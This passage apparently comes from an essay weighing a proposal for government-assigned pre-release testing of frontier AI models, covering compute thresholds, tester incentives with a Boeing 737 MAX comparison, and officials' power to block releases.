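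He raises some of the objections himself. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and lawmakers who act early may impose useless paperwork while missing the real danger. He thinks this was a good reason to wait in 2023 and 2024, but that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities have since settled the question for cybersecurity. The argument is weaker for the other dangers, since he writes only that biological risks "may" soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI may come not long after.

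The computing-power threshold is another weak point. Ansari explains that a developer can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. A model trained with a hundredth of the computing power might then match one above the threshold yet be exempt from the tests. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by also covering any model that reaches a certain level of ability, but someone would first have to test a model's ability to know whether it is covered.

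Aviation also shows the risk of relying on private testers. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. This happened even though Boeing had only one serious rival and its survival depended heavily on safe aircraft. Amodei's authorised testers would work outside the company, but if developers could choose among them, the testers would compete to be the most lenient. The government could remove most of that incentive by assigning the testers and paying them from a fee on all developers.

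Letting officials block a model's release would not affect Chinese open-weight models, but it would let them act on inspections of the leading labs. When METR disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, it could only publish its opinion. Under Amodei's proposal, a tester's finding of unacceptable risk would go to officials who could keep the model off the market.
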